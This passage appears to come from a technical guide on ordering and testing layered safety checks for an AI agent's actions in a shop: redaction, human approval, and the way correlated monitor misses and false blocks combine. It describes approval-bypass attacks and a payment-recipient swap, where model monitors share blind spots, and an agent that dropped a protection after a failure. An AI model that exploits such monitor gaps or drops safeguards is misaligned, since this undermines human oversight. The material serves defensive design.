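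Running the costly check less often can also affect accuracy. Chen and colleagues had the same model judge either all 1,220 actions in their AgentDojo test or only the 502 that earlier stages passed on to it. When the model judged every action, it wrongly stopped 99 of 868 safe actions and missed 5 of 352 unsafe ones. The staged system wrongly stopped 17 and missed 12. The early stages therefore prevented 82 false blocks but added seven misses, which is a good trade for most actions but perhaps not for irreversible ones. For this reason, an early check at levels 2 and 3 should be able to stop an output but not to exempt it from later checks.

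Redaction comes after the policy check because a rule may depend on the real data. If the shop masked card numbers first, a rule against putting them in notes would not trigger. Redaction comes before review because neither the reviewer model nor the employee needs the full number. The program then has to validate the payload again, since masking may have broken the schema or changed the meaning. Ma and colleagues apply the same principle to files, where a scan covers only the exact version scanned and any edit requires a new scan.

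Approval comes last because a person can only approve something that has stopped changing. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) identifies 17 security advisories about approval flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something it depended on, such as the contents of an approved script, had changed. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes an attack in which a web page replaces the recipient of a payment just after the user clicks "Approve". The defense compares the recipient and amount in the outgoing request with the ones the user saw.

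Every result should include the digest of the payload it applies to. Otherwise a program could combine a domain check passed by one version of the payload with an approval given to another, and run a version that never passed both. Santos-Grueiro's program rejects such combinations. It added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to each decision, so the delay is no reason to skip this step.

#### Disputes about the order

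A pipeline that checks only the final answer runs too late. As Sharma and Shah argue about guardrails near the output, an agent may already have read private data or called an outside service by then. Running the pipeline on every tool call, including lookups, removes most of this problem.

Some designers would redact earlier, before the model sees the data. This protects more systems, but *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that a layer that alters its input also changes what later layers see. Reversible placeholders are a reasonable compromise, because a policy program can look up what "[CARD_1]" stands for but the model can't.

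Checking permission at the end also makes sense, because permission can change while a request waits. For example, a manager might suspend refunds while the employee is reading the approval request. But checking only at the end would waste the employee's time on requests that policy forbids. Policy checks are fast, so the shop can run them both before review and just before payment.

Asking the employee to approve the plan before work starts is also useful, but the payload doesn't exist yet, so this can't replace the final approval.

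### Ten thousand outputs a day

Suppose the shop's systems produce 10,000 outputs a day: 9,000 at level 0, 900 at level 1, 90 at level 2 and 10 at level 3. If a person spent 30 seconds on each, reviewing them all would take 83 hours a day, the work of more than ten full-time employees. Reviewing only levels 2 and 3 would take 50 minutes, and reviewing only level 3 would take five minutes.

The saving depends on the grader. Let *s* be the share of harmful level 3 outputs that the grader rates so low that they skip review, and let *m* be the share of the remaining ones that review misses. If no other check stops them, the share that gets through is:

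total miss rate = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*

| Graded too low (*s*) | Total if review misses 10% | Total if review misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 28% | 20.8% |

The total can never fall below *s*, however good the review is. In the 5% row, a tenfold improvement in review cuts the total by little more than half. A developer with a weak grader should therefore improve the grader before paying for better reviewers.

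In Chen and colleagues' test, the misses added up in the same way. Of the 352 unsafe actions, the early stages let five through and the final judge let through another seven, for a total miss rate of 3.4%. Even with a perfect final judge, the rate would have been 1.4%.

Grading errors are also hard to notice because nobody looks at the affected outputs. If ten of the shop's outputs a day truly belong in level 3 and the grader places 5% of them too low, it makes one such error about every two days. An employee who spends 50 minutes a day reviewing 100 random outputs from levels 0 and 1 would find one roughly every 200 days. Deliberate tests of the grader are a much better use of that time.

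### How error rates combine

In most pipelines, any check can block an output. A harmless output then has to get past all of them, so false blocks accumulate. If the checks' mistakes are independent and their false-block rates are *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, then:

total false-block rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…

Five checks that each stop 2% of harmless outputs will together stop 9.6% of them if their errors are independent, but only 2% if all five stop the same outputs.

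A harmful output gets through only if every check misses it. It is tempting to multiply the miss rates, so that two checks that each miss 10% would together miss 1%. This is correct only if the checks fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two checks that look at the same input:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same outputs. If both miss rates are 10%, a correlation of 0.4 raises the rate at which both checks miss from 1% to 4.6%. At a correlation of 1, that rate is 10%, so the second check catches nothing the first one misses.

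In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this on 560 agent actions that a system should block. The checks were several language models and the rules from AgentTrust, which Yang also built.

| Checks | Missed by each alone | Predicted by multiplying | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

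The two models missed the same action almost five times as often as multiplying their separate miss rates would predict. Adding a third model from the same company lowered the share of actions that every model missed only from 5.2% to 4.6%. A model from a different company wasn't a clear improvement either, since its misses overlapped about as much. The overlap is probably partly due to some actions being hard for any model to judge, but Yang couldn't determine how much of it this explains. People's misses can also overlap with a model's, as they did in Anthropic's study of paid testers.

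The shop should therefore prefer a second check that works differently from the first, if it is also good at the task. On actions involving cloud services, which AgentTrust's rules weren't written for, the rules missed 53%. On another team's collection of risky commands, the commands the rules missed overlapped noticeably with those the models missed. Nobody was trying to beat the checks in these tests, and an attacker would look for outputs that all of them miss.

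A check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to a pipeline. Yang gave the rules an extra pack for cloud services, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when they ran alone. When the rules ran alongside three models, the pack made no difference, because other checks already stopped every action it would have caught.

A check's miss rate also depends on how referrals to a person are scored. One model answered "review" for 47 of the 560 actions instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those answers counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. A developer should count a referral as a catch only if somebody will deal with it, and even then should allow for that person's misses.

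False blocks can also be more common than separate measurements suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven defenses against harmful chatbot prompts individually and estimated from the results that the combined false-refusal rate would be 60%. The actual rate for the assembled defenses was 83%. Those defenses differ from the shop's checks, but a pipeline's error rate can be measured reliably only by testing the whole pipeline.

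### Logs and tests

For each output, the log should record the impact level, the payload's digest, every check's decision and version, who approved the output, and what finally ran. It should also record which model answered. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5 and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had handled 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field that names the model for each call.

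The shop can test the pipeline by disconnecting the payment service and feeding in bad outputs. The test set should include the $480 refund, a refund that the shop has already paid, a reply containing another customer's address, a file-sharing request that looks like level 1, and an approved payload whose amount changes before execution. It also needs plenty of harmless outputs so that the shop can measure false blocks. If the pipeline stops all of 300 independent bad outputs of one kind, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of that kind.

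During these tests, every check should run on every output, even after one has flagged it. In normal use the process stops at the first flag, so the ordinary log doesn't record whether later checks would have caught the same mistake. Without that information, the developer can't measure how often different checks miss the same mistakes.

The tests should also break each check on purpose, by making it time out, return nothing or return nonsense. They should look at more than whether the agent finished its task. In Ma and colleagues' first experiment, the agent dropped a protection after a failure in 50 runs and still completed the task in 39 of them, so those 39 would have looked like successes.

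The whole set needs to run again whenever any model changes, including the reviewer. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), which simulates attacks on AI operators in control rooms, the same guardrails cut the attackers' success by 11 to 17 percentage points with GPT-5.4 mini but raised it by about 10 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. Yang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and wrongly flagged 4. A company that switched its reviewer from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 would get far fewer complaints about false blocks and might not notice the extra misses.

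An earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6, with different instructions and batch sizes, flagged only six harmless actions, so the model's version wasn't the only cause. So the shop should also retest the reviewer whenever its prompt changes. Since a provider can switch models without warning, the shop should run a small part of the set every day.
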